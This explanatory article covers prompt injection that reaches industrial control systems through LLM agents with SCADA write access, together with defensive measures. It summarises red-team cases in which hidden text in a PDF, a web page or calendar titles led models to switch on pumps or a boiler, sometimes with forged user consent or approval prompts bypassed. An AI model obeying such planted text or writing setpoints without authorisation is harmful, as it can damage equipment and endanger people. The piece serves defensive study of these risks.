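# Prompt injection that crosses from IT networks into industrial control systems

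## Control systems, language-model agents and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. If the software can only write replies, the attack affects only those replies, but if it is also connected to machinery, a sentence in an email or a maintenance report can cause it to send a command to a pump.

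Such an attack crosses between two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles an organisation's data, including its email, documents and business systems. Operational technology (OT) consists of programmable systems that monitor or change physical equipment and processes. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines OT in essentially this way, and counts building automation, transport systems and badge-controlled doors as OT alongside factory and utility controls. OT once ran in isolation, on specialised hardware with proprietary protocols. It has since adopted ordinary computers, operating systems and network protocols, largely because companies wanted remote access and a link to their business systems, and has lost much of its isolation in the process.

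### From the operator's screen to the pump and back

Suppose a water utility keeps three metres of water in a tank and an operator wants to raise the level to four. She uses a human-machine interface, a screen that shows the state of the plant and lets her change it. The screen is part of a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software operators use to monitor and control a plant, often one spread over many kilometres. Each quantity on the screen has a name in the system, called a tag. One tag might refer to the measured water level, another to the pump's on/off state, and another to the setpoint, which is the level the utility wants. The operator changes the setpoint from 3.0 to 4.0.

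The SCADA server sends the new setpoint by cable or radio to a programmable logic controller (PLC) at the pumping station. A PLC is a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors by fixed logic loaded by an engineer. This one compares the measured water level with the setpoint and runs the pump while the level is too low. The tank is a metre short, so the PLC switches the motor on, then switches it off when the level reaches four metres. Meanwhile, the server collects the current values from the PLC at regular intervals (Stouffer and colleagues give 5 and 60 seconds as examples), and the operator watches the level rise on her screen.

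Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action feeds into the next. The loop repeats every few milliseconds or every few minutes, depending on the process, and doesn't need an operator watching the screen.

The operator changed only the setpoint, and the PLC's program then controlled the pump. Anyone else who can change the setpoint can therefore affect the pump without knowing about motors or the PLC's program. The basic loop does not check whether a setpoint is sensible unless an engineer has added a check. Stouffer and colleagues list an operator typing 100 instead of 10 among the ordinary accidents.

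Write access is the ability to change values or logic in a control system. It comes in degrees. One account may read every tag but write none, another may write setpoints, and another may replace the PLC's program. Some PLCs have a physical key switch, which Stouffer and colleagues want left at "Run" except while somebody is programming the device. The switch protects the program but is less help with setpoints, which operators have to change while the plant is running.

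### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly sort an industrial company's computers and devices into the levels of the Purdue model, with physical equipment at the bottom and office systems at the top. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies.

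| Level | What sits there | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Devices in contact with the process | Sensors, valves, pump motors |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, line or cell | SCADA, operators' screens |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Historians (databases of past readings), production management systems |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Email, documents, business systems |

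In the water utility, the level sensor and the pump are at level 0, the PLC is at level 1, and the SCADA server and the operator's screen are at level 2. Her email is at level 4. Stouffer and colleagues recommend firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so a machine at level 4 cannot communicate directly with anything at level 2 or below.

CISA and its partners typically place language models at levels 4 and 5, the top of the table, where they may work on data that the plant has exported. The machine learning at levels 0 to 3 is mostly predictive. It looks for early signs of equipment failure in sensor readings and does not take written instructions. Several boundaries therefore separate an injected instruction from equipment such as a pump, but only as long as nobody gives a program at level 4 a route to the lower levels.

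### Safety, availability and security

IT and OT staff have different priorities. In IT, according to Stouffer and colleagues, the confidentiality and integrity of data come first, and the main consequence of a failure is a delay to business. In OT, human safety comes first, followed by protection of the process. Among the usual security goals, OT staff put integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality.

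The reason is physical. An office can restart a mail server at lunchtime and lose twenty minutes. Many industrial processes run continuously and cannot stop and start like that, so operators plan outages days or weeks ahead, and even a momentary unplanned stop may be unacceptable. A leaked tank level, by comparison, usually harms nobody. (Engineering documents are another matter. CISA and its partners regard network and logic diagrams as highly valuable to attackers.)

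The same priorities leave many plants with old software. OT equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT, and a security patch has to wait until both the vendor and the plant have tested it. Many OT systems lack encryption, error logs or even passwords. Such plants depend heavily on keeping intruders off the network.

Functional safety means protecting people and equipment from hazards in the process, such as an overflow, excess pressure, or a motor that starts while somebody has a hand in the machine. Security means protecting systems from attackers. A float switch that cuts the pump when the tank is nearly full is a safety measure, and it works whether a worn sensor, a tired operator or a hacker caused the overfilling. A password on the SCADA server is a security measure and would not prevent overfilling caused by a worn sensor.

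Safety and security can conflict. A login screen that locks after three wrong passwords is sensible in an office but dangerous in a control room during an emergency. Stouffer and colleagues insist that any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable. Safety and security can also fail together, as when an intruder changes an alarm threshold and the operators get no warning of a dangerous state. Hazardous plants often keep a safety system separate from the ordinary control system so that a failure in one does not disable the other.

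### How an agent turns text into action

A language model on its own only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one at a time. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can trigger actions and it can carry out those steps itself.

A developer writes a program around a language model and supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it needs. The program sends this list to the model together with the user's request. When the model outputs a tool request in the agreed format, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input as further text. The model then continues and may request another tool.

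A structured request of this kind is a tool call. To read the tank level, the model might output `read_tag("TANK1_LEVEL")`, and to change the setpoint, `write_tag("TANK1_SETPOINT", 4.0)`. Both are short strings of characters, and the second moves water only because the surrounding program carries it out.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Developers used to write separate code for each connection. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how an MCP server exposes data or tools and an AI application connects to the server as a client. Its maintainers compare the protocol to a USB-C port. For industry, this means that once somebody has written an MCP server for a SCADA system, any compatible AI application with permission to connect can use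 it.

Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July 2026 version, includes a sample tool call that consists mainly of a tool name, `search`, and one argument, "otters". A request to change a setpoint would have the same form, with a different tool name and arguments. The new version also repeats the tool's name in a header outside the message body, where a gateway can check it and refuse the call. A gateway that checked only the header could block every call to `write_tag`, but it could not distinguish a setpoint of 4 from one of 40.

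The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on the text it is given. It also states that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, but in technical standards "should" marks a strong recommendation that a developer may have reasons to set aside. The protocol does not require any particular way of involving the user.

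### Why a document can take control of an agent

The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and any document the agent opens as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words in which it processes text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the danger by comparing it with an older attack, SQL injection. In that attack, someone types database commands into an input such as the name field of a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's entry to the database separately, so the database never executes the entry as a command.

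A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Inside it, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give some instructions priority or by marking off a document as data, but these methods do not create that separation within the model. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. This is a judgment about current language models, not a proof, but it applies to the agents that plant owners connect today.

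David C prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone can trick into using privileges they don't have themselves. The worst outcome is then whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, including writing setpoints if the agent can write them.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the agent's input, which requires access to the agent. For instance, the attacker might tell a plant's chat assistant to disregard its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, so that it acts on them without its user intending it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview, while the recruiter sees an ordinary CV.

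In an industrial company, the injected instructions might arrive in a supplier's manual, a maintenance ticket or an email attachment, and an employee could trigger them through an ordinary request for a summary. Indirect injection is probably the more important route for control systems, because far more people can send the company a document than can type into a control-room assistant.

### Injection, AI-assisted attack and agent error

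Accounts of AI and industrial control often conflate events with different causes. Suppose the setpoint for a utility's tank changes overnight from 4 to 40. The cause may be prompt injection, in which case an outsider planted text, the utility's own agent processed it, and the agent wrote the new value using access the utility had granted it.

It may instead be an AI-assisted attack, in which the outsider used a language model to help find a hole in the network and change the value. This can happen even if the utility has no AI of its own. Or there may have been no attacker, and the agent made an error, such as losing a decimal point or producing a plausible but false figure (a hallucination).

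CISA and its partners list prompt injection among the cybersecurity risks of AI systems, cover hallucination under reliability, and mention the expected growth in AI-enabled attacks on IT and OT in their advice on incident response. Stouffer and colleagues divide threats more generally into adversarial and accidental ones. Under this division, prompt injection and AI-assisted attacks are adversarial, while agent error is accidental.

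Prompt injection, a stolen password and an agent's own error all have the same effect on the pump, but they need different remedies. Filtering hidden instructions out of incoming documents addresses injection but not a stolen password, and a stronger password does not restrict an agent that already has a valid one. Removing the agent's write access would keep both injection and the agent's errors from affecting the pump, but it would not stop an intruder who got in another way. The float switch in the tank helps in all three cases.

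Real cases can be harder to classify. An attacker may use a language model to draft the planted text. An agent may also act on a badly worded but innocent note in a maintenance log, which is an error because nobody wrote the note to steer an agent. The tool call looks identical whether the note was planted or innocent, so an investigator needs a record of what the agent had read before making the call. The investigator also needs to know that the agent made the call. For this purpose, CISA and its partners recommend that logs give an AI system an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines.

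## How an agent comes to connect the office network to the plant

Companies build routes through the levels of the Purdue model because engineers want to work on the SCADA server from their desks and managers want production figures. An agent can often use a route the company has already approved for a person, and if it needs a new one, the company usually approves that too.

### Zones and conduits

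ISA/IEC 62443 is a series of standards for securing industrial control systems, from the International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A plant that follows these standards divides its equipment into zones, which are connected by conduits. *How to Define Zones and Conduits*, written by consultant Maximillian Kon for ISA's cybersecurity alliance (ISAGCA), defines a zone as a group of assets that share the same security requirements. ISA (2020) defines a conduit as a "logical grouping of communication channels" that connects two or more zones and has common security requirements.

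A conduit can be a whole plant network or a single serial cable between two computers. Kon notes that one PLC can easily connect to ten or more conduits, so even a controller that looks isolated on a diagram may be connected to many other devices.

Under the standard, the plant first defines the system under consideration and divides it into zones and conduits. It then assesses the risk for each zone and conduit, sets a target security level for each, and documents the requirements.

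In the water utility, the office computers might form one zone, and the SCADA server, the operator's screen and the PLC another. The utility blocks all traffic between the two except through one conduit, a remote connection that engineers use to maintain the SCADA server. A short firewall rule enforces this by allowing only an engineer's laptop to connect to the SCADA server, using one protocol, after a login.

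Suppose an engineer installs an agent on his laptop and asks it to summarise a service bulletin from the pump supplier. The bulletin contains a hidden instruction to set the tank level to 40 metres, and the agent sends that value to the SCADA server. The connection starts at the permitted laptop, uses the permitted protocol and carries the engineer's valid login. It satisfies every part of the rule, so the firewall allows it. The utility could configure the firewall to reject all writes, but then the engineer could not do his job.

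Attackers were moving from IT networks into plants long before language models existed. Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory say that over 70% of attacks on operational technology (OT) begin in IT, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026). Xu Zou of Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls, blames a "persistent assumption of isolation", under which a plant's defences begin only when an attacker reaches the plant floor.

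### The confused deputy

The agent on the engineer's laptop is a confused deputy in David C's sense. It had the engineer's authority because he had logged in to the SCADA server, and it got its instruction from whoever tampered with the bulletin. The attacker could not have logged in to the server, and the engineer would never have asked for 40 metres.

Every check along the way passes. The firewall matches the laptop's address, the SCADA server verifies the login, and the PLC accepts a properly formed value from the SCADA server. These checks establish whether the account may change the setpoint, but not who wanted the change.

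Intruders already exploit this gap with stolen logins. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, polled nearly 700 practitioners for its general 2026 survey of industrial security. Compromised credentials shared between IT and OT tied with ransomware as the most frequently cited type of incident, at 31% each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need to steal a login, because the agent is already logged in.

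People can be confused deputies too. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), which covers a second SANS survey on AI threats to OT, reports that plants often approve field changes and after-hours remote access by phone or radio once somebody recognises the caller's voice. One in five respondents had encountered deepfakes used in social engineering of site staff. But an engineer asked for 40 metres of water will probably remember that the tank is five metres tall, while an agent may have only the tank's tag name to go on.

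### Four ways to connect an agent

How much an attacker can do depends on what the agent reads and what it can command. The table shows four typical arrangements, though a real product may combine several.

| Arrangement | What it reads | Who could plant text | What it can command | Is there a person between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant on an engineer's laptop, with a SCADA connector | Email, documents, web pages, tags | Almost anyone who can send the engineer a document | Up to everything the engineer's account can change | Only if the agent has to ask for approval |
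| Cloud optimiser that writes setpoints back | Plant readings, schedules, sometimes written notes | Authors of the notes, if a language model reads them | The setpoints it manages | Often not |
| Assistant inside the plant | Alarms, work orders, manuals | Suppliers, contractors, staff who file work orders | Nothing if it only advises; more if it has write access | The operator, if it only advises |
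| Coding assistant for PLC logic | Specifications, existing programs, example code | Suppliers, authors of shared code | Nothing directly | The engineer who loads the program |

#### The engineer's laptop

A company may not know that it has the first arrangement. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an opinion piece in Manufacturing Business Technology, disputes the common belief among industrial companies that AI has not reached their control systems. An engineer may install an agent to automate reports or analyse logs, or the agent may come with office software that the company approved for other reasons. Either way, the agent has the permissions of whoever is logged in, including any access to a SCADA dashboard.

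The piece illustrates this with invented cases. In one, an engineer asks an agent to make his laptop run faster, and the agent deletes some large files that nobody seems to be using. Some of them are production records that the company must keep, stored on a shared drive that the engineer reaches through a remote session. The agent makes this error without any attacker involved, but a planted instruction could cause the same deletion through the same session. Perimeter defences would not stop either deletion.

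AI tools that employees use without approval are usually called shadow AI. A 2025 IBM study, summarised in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, found that 20% of responding organisations had suffered a breach because of shadow AI. The study covered organisations in general, so the figure gives little idea of how many engineering laptops with plant access run an unapproved agent.

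A connector that the company installs on purpose is easier to restrict than an agent that operates the engineer's open windows. If the connector is an MCP server, the company can leave `write_tag` off its list of tools. An agent that operates the windows has no such list and can do whatever the engineer could do with a mouse and keyboard.

#### The cloud optimiser

A cloud optimiser collects readings from the plant, calculates better operating values on a remote server and sends them back as setpoints. At the water utility, it might fill the tank at night when electricity is cheap. The PLC follows each new setpoint without the operator having to type it in, which is much of the appeal.

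Prompt injection threatens only some of these systems. Many optimisers accept only numbers, such as flow rates and prices, so a sentence in a supplier's email has no effect on them. An attacker would instead have to falsify the readings or break into the cloud service. CISA and its partners point out that collecting a plant's operational data in one place creates a separate risk, because an attacker who obtains it can plan a more precise attack on the process.

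The optimiser becomes exposed to injection when its maker adds a language model that reads free text. The utility might reasonably want this so that the optimiser can account for a maintenance note saying that a pump will be out of service on Thursday. But anybody who can write a maintenance note may then be able to influence the setpoint.

#### The assistant inside the plant

The third arrangement may have no internet connection. Roy Kok of Mitsubishi Electric Iconics Digital Solutions, which makes the GENESIS software for operators' screens and SCADA, told Food Engineering that on-site AI will come in two forms. One is a fully contained language model that works through the software's programming interfaces. The other is narrower machine learning for specific jobs, such as the fault detection his company is prototyping in GENESIS.

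A contained model keeps the plant's data from leaking out, but it does much less against injection, because an attacker who gets text in may not need to get anything out. Staff can carry suppliers' manuals and contractors' work orders into an isolated plant on a USB drive. In the SANS survey on AI threats, 24% of respondents named removable media as an entry point for attacks, up from 15% a year earlier. The category includes engineering laptops and the drives vendors use to deliver patches and project files. The usual worry is malware, but a manual with a hidden instruction could arrive the same way, and a malware scanner might not flag it.

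If the assistant only gives advice, the planted text can't affect the plant unless the operator follows that advice. She would reject a recommendation to fill the tank to 40 metres, but she might ignore a high-level alarm if the assistant falsely attributed it to sensor maintenance. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. The operator is therefore likely to become a less reliable check the longer she uses the assistant.

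#### The coding assistant

As long as loading a program remains a manual job, a coding assistant's work reaches the PLC only through an engineer. The assistant reads a specification, the existing program and perhaps example code, and proposes new logic. An attacker could plant an instruction in a comment in the example code. The PLC never executes comments, but the language model processes them with the rest of the code. The engineer then reviews the result, turns the key switch and loads the program.

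Altered logic that passes that review can do more harm than a bad setpoint, because the PLC's program determines how the PLC responds to every later setpoint. It could, for example, omit the check that rejects a level of 40. The altered logic keeps running after the engineer has closed the assistant, and the plant's logs record only that an authorised person loaded a program. A reviewer is also much more likely to overlook one missing condition in several hundred lines of logic than one absurd number on a screen.

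Assistants that help to build and configure control software may reach many plants before assistants that operate equipment. Kok expects AI to affect this configuration work early because automation systems are largely disconnected from the internet. His company is adding an assistant to GENESIS that generates graphic symbols for operators' screens. Each symbol includes scaling, alarm levels and actions as well as a picture, so a faulty one could display three metres when the tank holds four. Kok also describes assistants that build whole applications from a prompt, and systems that may eventually detect new equipment and configure themselves. These are a vendor's plans and expectations, but self-configuring systems would remove the engineer who loads each change.

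### How many plants let AI write

Help Net Security reports that 37% of organisations in the SANS survey on AI threats are using or piloting AI to automate OT, optimise production or control a process. In 26% of the operational deployments, the AI has write access to control systems, usually through the cloud. A further 26% of respondents did not know whether their AI had write access.

If both figures have the same base, in about half of the deployments the AI can write to the control system or the respondent cannot rule it out.

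Multiplying 37% by 26% gives an estimate that AI can write to control systems at about one organisation in ten, provided that "operational" deployments include the pilots in the 37%. If the term covers only live systems, the share with live write access is smaller, although some of the unsure respondents would raise it. The figures do not measure exposure to prompt injection, because they cover AI of every kind and many of these systems may be numerical optimisers that read no text.

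Help Net Security's account also omits the number of respondents, and the nearly 700 practitioners in the general SANS survey are a separate sample. SANS announced the results in *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), which lists a speaker from the security company OPSWAT alongside the survey's author, Michael Hoffman. The percentages are best read as a rough indication that write access is neither universal nor rare.

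Palo Alto Networks surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders at critical infrastructure operators, and 19% used AI across four or more operational areas (Help Net Security, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*, 2026). This is compatible with the SANS figure of 37%, which counts even organisations with a single pilot.

### Why the write path may go undocumented

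A company may not know whether its AI can change a setpoint. Hoffman, as Help Net Security reports, explains that three suppliers are typically involved: an AI platform, a cloud host and the automation vendor whose equipment the system reaches. None of them documents whether the combination can send commands to the control system.

The water utility's optimiser shows how this could happen. The AI company documents the model's output, a recommended tank level every fifteen minutes, the cloud host documents its logins and encryption, and the SCADA vendor documents that its interface accepts writes from any client with a suitable role. All three documents may be accurate, but someone who read only one could not tell that the model can change the tank's setpoint. Whether it can depends on the role the utility or its contractor assigned when connecting the parts, perhaps by ticking one box on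 a settings page.

The utility is the obvious party to trace the whole path, but few companies seem to do so. In a Takepoint Research survey on AI in OT cybersecurity, only 11.9% of respondents had formally reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect the physical process, safety systems or the plant's ability to keep running. The figure comes from Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a press release from one of the survey's sponsors. Nozomi sells OT security products and benefits from a worrying number, though this one is consistent with the uncertainty in the SANS results.

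### Does following ISA/IEC 62443 remove the risk?

Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, takes a more relaxed view, telling Food Engineering that plants that follow ISA/IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI", meaning AI built into products such as SCADA software. He argues that zones and conduits permit only communication that the plant has explicitly allowed, so the firewall blocks embedded AI from communicating outside its zone unless the plant allows it.

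A firewall that blocks everything not on its list protects the plant in an important class of cases. Suppose an update to the utility's SCADA software includes an assistant that contacts the maker's cloud service. Nobody at the utility asked for the assistant, and perhaps nobody noticed it. The firewall still prevents it from sending out plant data or receiving instructions from the cloud, and the utility doesn't need to know anything about language models to be protected.

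Reynolds's condition concerns communication out of the zone, but prompt injection depends on incoming text. A contained assistant can read a supplier's manual that arrived through an approved file transfer or on a USB drive, then write a setpoint to a PLC in its own zone without the command crossing a zone boundary. In this case, blocking outside connections protects the plant only if the assistant has no write access or never receives text from outsiders.

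Reynolds's argument is even less reassuring once the plant approves a conduit for the AI. A cloud optimiser needs a connection to the control system, so the company that buys one adds it to the list of allowed traffic. The engineer's laptop is already on the list. Reynolds was speaking of embedded AI, so his claim does not cover an agent on a laptop. In both cases the firewall works as configured, and the confused deputy has a permitted route to the PLC.

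Reynolds could reply that the standard requires more than a firewall. A plant that followed it properly would assess the risk of the optimiser's conduit, notice that it carries commands, and restrict it, for example by making it read-only. Kon similarly writes that segmentation is necessary but not enough without further countermeasures. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, a maker of industrial controls, also told Food Engineering that AI doesn't fundamentally change how plants should manage cybersecurity.

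Reynolds's claim is much stronger on this fuller reading, but it now depends on somebody having recognised the agent as a deputy that outsiders can instruct. A risk assessment that lists the optimiser as a trusted vendor connection, or the laptop as an engineer's workstation, would meet the documentation requirements but miss this risk. The zones limit which equipment a misled agent can reach, but the plant still has to decide what the agent may read and write on that equipment.

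## How hidden text becomes a command to equipment

At the water utility, a hidden sentence in a pump supplier's bulletin has to get through six steps before it can change the tank's setpoint. The table lists these steps, from the supplier's document to the control system, and what can stop the sentence along the way.

| Step | At the water utility | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Somebody plants the text | An attacker hides a sentence in a service bulletin | Accepting documents only from known senders; removing invisible text on arrival |
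| 2. The agent reads it | The engineer asks for a summary of the bulletin | Keeping outside documents away from any agent that has plant tools |
| 3. The model treats it as an instruction | The sentence steers what the model outputs next | Training and written warnings, which work some of the time |
| 4. The model issues a tool call | It outputs `write_tag("TANK1_SETPOINT", 40)` | Leaving the write tool off the agent's list |
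| 5. The call passes approval | The agent shows the call to the engineer, or skips this step | An engineer who reads the request and refuses it |
| 6. Software carries out the command | The MCP server passes the value to the SCADA server | A read-only account; a limit on the values the system accepts |

At step 3, the outcome depends on how the model responds to a particular text, so training can make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out. Withholding the write tool at step 4 blocks the attack however badly the text has misled the model, unless the agent can also operate the windows the engineer has open on screen. Ordinary access controls may not help at all. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), a study of MCP designs, points out that injected instructions can change which tools an agent uses, and in what order, without appearing to violate any access rule.

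Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes a shorter version of this path, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger calls the AI Kill Chain. A prompt injection turns the agent into a confused deputy, which then makes an automatic tool call. Willison stresses "automatic" because many agents try to break the chain by asking a person to confirm every call. Some attacks get around this by first rewriting the agent's settings so it no longer asks before using dangerous tools.

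Completing step 6 means only that the control system has a new value. According to the instructions for *PLCBench* (2026), a test of AI agents with access to PLCs, reading a value back can confirm a write, but only feedback from the process can show a physical effect.

### Where planted text gets in

According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker only needs to place text somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, email, document, database record or another program's response. In a plant, the database record might be a work order.

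Industrial documents can carry an injection as far as step 3. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on paperwork tasks that included procurement, customs classification, quality inspection and predictive maintenance. Of 3,000 injection trials, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. Texts meant to falsify the output worked best in every task, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in predictive maintenance. Success rates for texts meant to suppress information varied much more, from 27% in predictive maintenance to 78% in quality inspection. A successful attack produced a false document, not a command to equipment, but somebody may decide whether to service a pump based on a maintenance report.

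Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, examine a less obvious route, injection through log entries that language models read for security teams. Many systems record the username from a failed login, so an attacker may be able to put text in the log without ever logging in. An assistant that helps operators with alarm and event logs would have the same weakness if outsiders could influence the wording of an entry.

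A robot that can read may pick up instructions from its physical surroundings, such as a notice on a wall or a label on a machine, and one that takes spoken orders may pick them up from a loudspeaker. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks through cameras, microphones and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. False LiDAR readings can make a robot detect an obstacle that isn't there, but they contain no words, so they are closer to a falsified tank level reading than to prompt injection.

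The same survey covers attackers who intercept the traffic between a robot and a language model in the cloud. If the attacker alters the robot's outgoing request, planted text reaches the model as it does in other prompt injections. The attacker can also alter the reply, for instance by replacing a command to stop cleaning with a command to continue. That skips steps 1 to 5, so even a model that resisted every injection would not prevent it.

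### A salary letter and a pump

In July 2025, the pseudonymous security researcher veganmosfet reported getting a hidden sentence through all six steps. *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, published on the researcher's blog *IT meets OT*, concerns an open-source MCP server that connects AI applications to WinCC V8, a Siemens SCADA system. The server can read and write tags.

The AI application was Claude Desktop, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the free plan. Instead of using WinCC, veganmosfet built a simple mock-up of it that could answer the server's requests.

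The planted text arrived in a PDF attached to an email. To a person, the PDF looked like an ordinary request for a salary review, but it ended with a sentence in small white letters on a white background that told the agent to switch on a pump. The sentence was also encoded, so a search for the pump's name would have found nothing, but the model could decode it.

The user asked only for a summary. Claude summarized the salary letter as normal, then called the tool that writes tag values. No approval request appeared because the user had earlier clicked "always accept". The post attributes that choice to fatigue with approval requests.

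The post presents this test as an incident at a fictional factory, where the pump starts during the wrong phase of operation and damages several machines. The test only changed a tag in a mock-up, and a real WinCC installation might have refused the write if the server's account lacked permission. The author had also built the mock-up, and so knew the exact name of the pump's tag. The post shows one successful run, with screenshots, and does not report how many attempts failed.

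Even so, the parts that mattered for steps 2 to 4, a commercial AI application and a connector that anybody could download, were real. According to veganmosfet, the MCP server had no bug. It did what a connector with write access should do, and the fault lay in the agent, which does not distinguish instructions from the material it reads.

The post also compares the attack with what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", the three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Switching on the pump needed only untrusted text and an agent able to act. Blocking all of a plant's outgoing connections therefore removes one condition for data theft but leaves both conditions for an unwanted write.

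### Six more models

A November 2025 follow-up by veganmosfet, *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, moved the planted text to a web page and tried more models. The target was a new mock-up with a handful of data points, including a pump, a flow rate, a tank level and an alarm. Because the author wrote a small agent that records every message, the post shows in detail how step 2 leads to step 4.

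After the agent fetches the page and passes its contents to the model, the model may answer the user or make another tool call. Developers want it to be able to make further calls, since an agent limited to one call per request would be much less useful. The same ability allows a page to trigger a write before the user has seen any of the summary.

The log for Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, shows that the software assembling the model's input put the tool's result, which contained the page's text, inside a block labelled as the user's turn. Only an extra pair of tags marked the text as coming from a tool rather than the user.

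All six models switched on the pump despite two written warnings. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the model to prefer safe, read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else, and the write tool's description stated that the tool controlled real industrial equipment.

| Model | What it took |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | One hidden text, which worked on all four open-weight models |
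| Qwen3-coder-30B | The same text |
| gpt-oss-120b | The same text |
| MiniMax-M2 (230 billion parameters) | The same text |
| GPT-4o | A different text |
| GPT-5 | A more elaborate text and, according to the author, more effort |

The post gives no trial counts, so "six out of six" means that each model failed at least once after an unknown number of attempts. That isn't enough to calculate a success rate, or to rank the models beyond the author's impression that bigger ones are harder to manipulate. The agent had no approval step, so the experiment didn't test step 5. All six models date from November 2025 or earlier, and later ones may respond differently to the same texts.

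The hidden text that worked on the open-weight models included a forged exchange in which the user gave permission. A model that asks for consent in the conversation can be fooled this way because it receives both the question and the answer as text. A confirmation box displayed by the agent's own program is much harder to forge from a web page. The hidden text used on GPT-4o gave the wrong kind of value for the pump's tag, but the model corrected the mistake and wrote the right kind, so the attack still worked.

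Afterwards the author complained to GPT-5 about the broken factory. It apologised, acknowledged that it had changed the value without authorisation, and offered to switch the pump off again. The reply is weak evidence about why the model changed the value, but it shows that the model could state the rule it had just broken.

Crude attacks do fail at step 3. In another post using a similar set-up, *Prompt Injection 101 with n8n*, veganmosfet (2025) created a web page with a hidden, plain request to switch on the pump. n8n is a tool for building automated workflows. The Chinese model GLM-4.6 repeated the instruction to the user, warned that it would affect real equipment, and asked whether to go ahead. A developer would hope for this response, but the model described the page as what appeared to be an automation project specification and did not mention that the instruction was invisible to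 the user. An engineer working on such a project might have said yes.

### A calendar invitation and a boiler

The pumps in those experiments were values in a program. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (August 2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair made commercial assistants based on Google's Gemini models operate real equipment, though in their own apartments and through their own accounts. The attacker needed the victim's email address and a way to share something with the victim, such as a calendar invitation.

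The invitation's title contained the planted text. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the assistant read the titles, including the planted instruction. The instruction was to wait until the user typed a routine word such as "thanks", and then to use Google Home, which controls smart appliances. When the user thanked the assistant for reading out the calendar, the boiler came on. With other titles, the same method opened the windows and switched on the lights.

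The delay was there because of how Gemini's assistant is built. It has a central model, called the orchestrator, and several specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for the home. Google had built in two protections against this kind of crossover. Only the orchestrator may start another agent, so the calendar agent can't call the home agent. Each agent also works in its own private context and passes only its output to the orchestrator.

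But the calendar agent's output had to include the event titles the user asked for, so the planted text entered the orchestrator's context as part of a legitimate answer. When the user typed "thanks", a new turn began, and the orchestrator started the home agent itself, which it was allowed to do. Neither protection was formally broken, because the calendar agent never started another agent and its private context stayed private.

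The delay probably also makes an attack harder to trace, because the last entry in the record before the boiler starts is a polite remark from the user, and the invitation may be many lines earlier.

Nassi and colleagues analysed 14 scenarios and rated each by combining its likelihood with its worst consequence. They adapted this method from a cybersecurity standard for cars.

| Risk rating | Scenarios |
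|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening the windows, stealing emails, a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing details of meetings, phishing |
| High | Abusive messages, switching on the boiler, switching the lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, adding or deleting calendar events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

Only three of the 14 scenarios involve household equipment. The researchers did not newly demonstrate all 14. They took the disinformation scenario from earlier work by Rehberger, and argued that phishing and the worm were extensions of attacks they had carried out.

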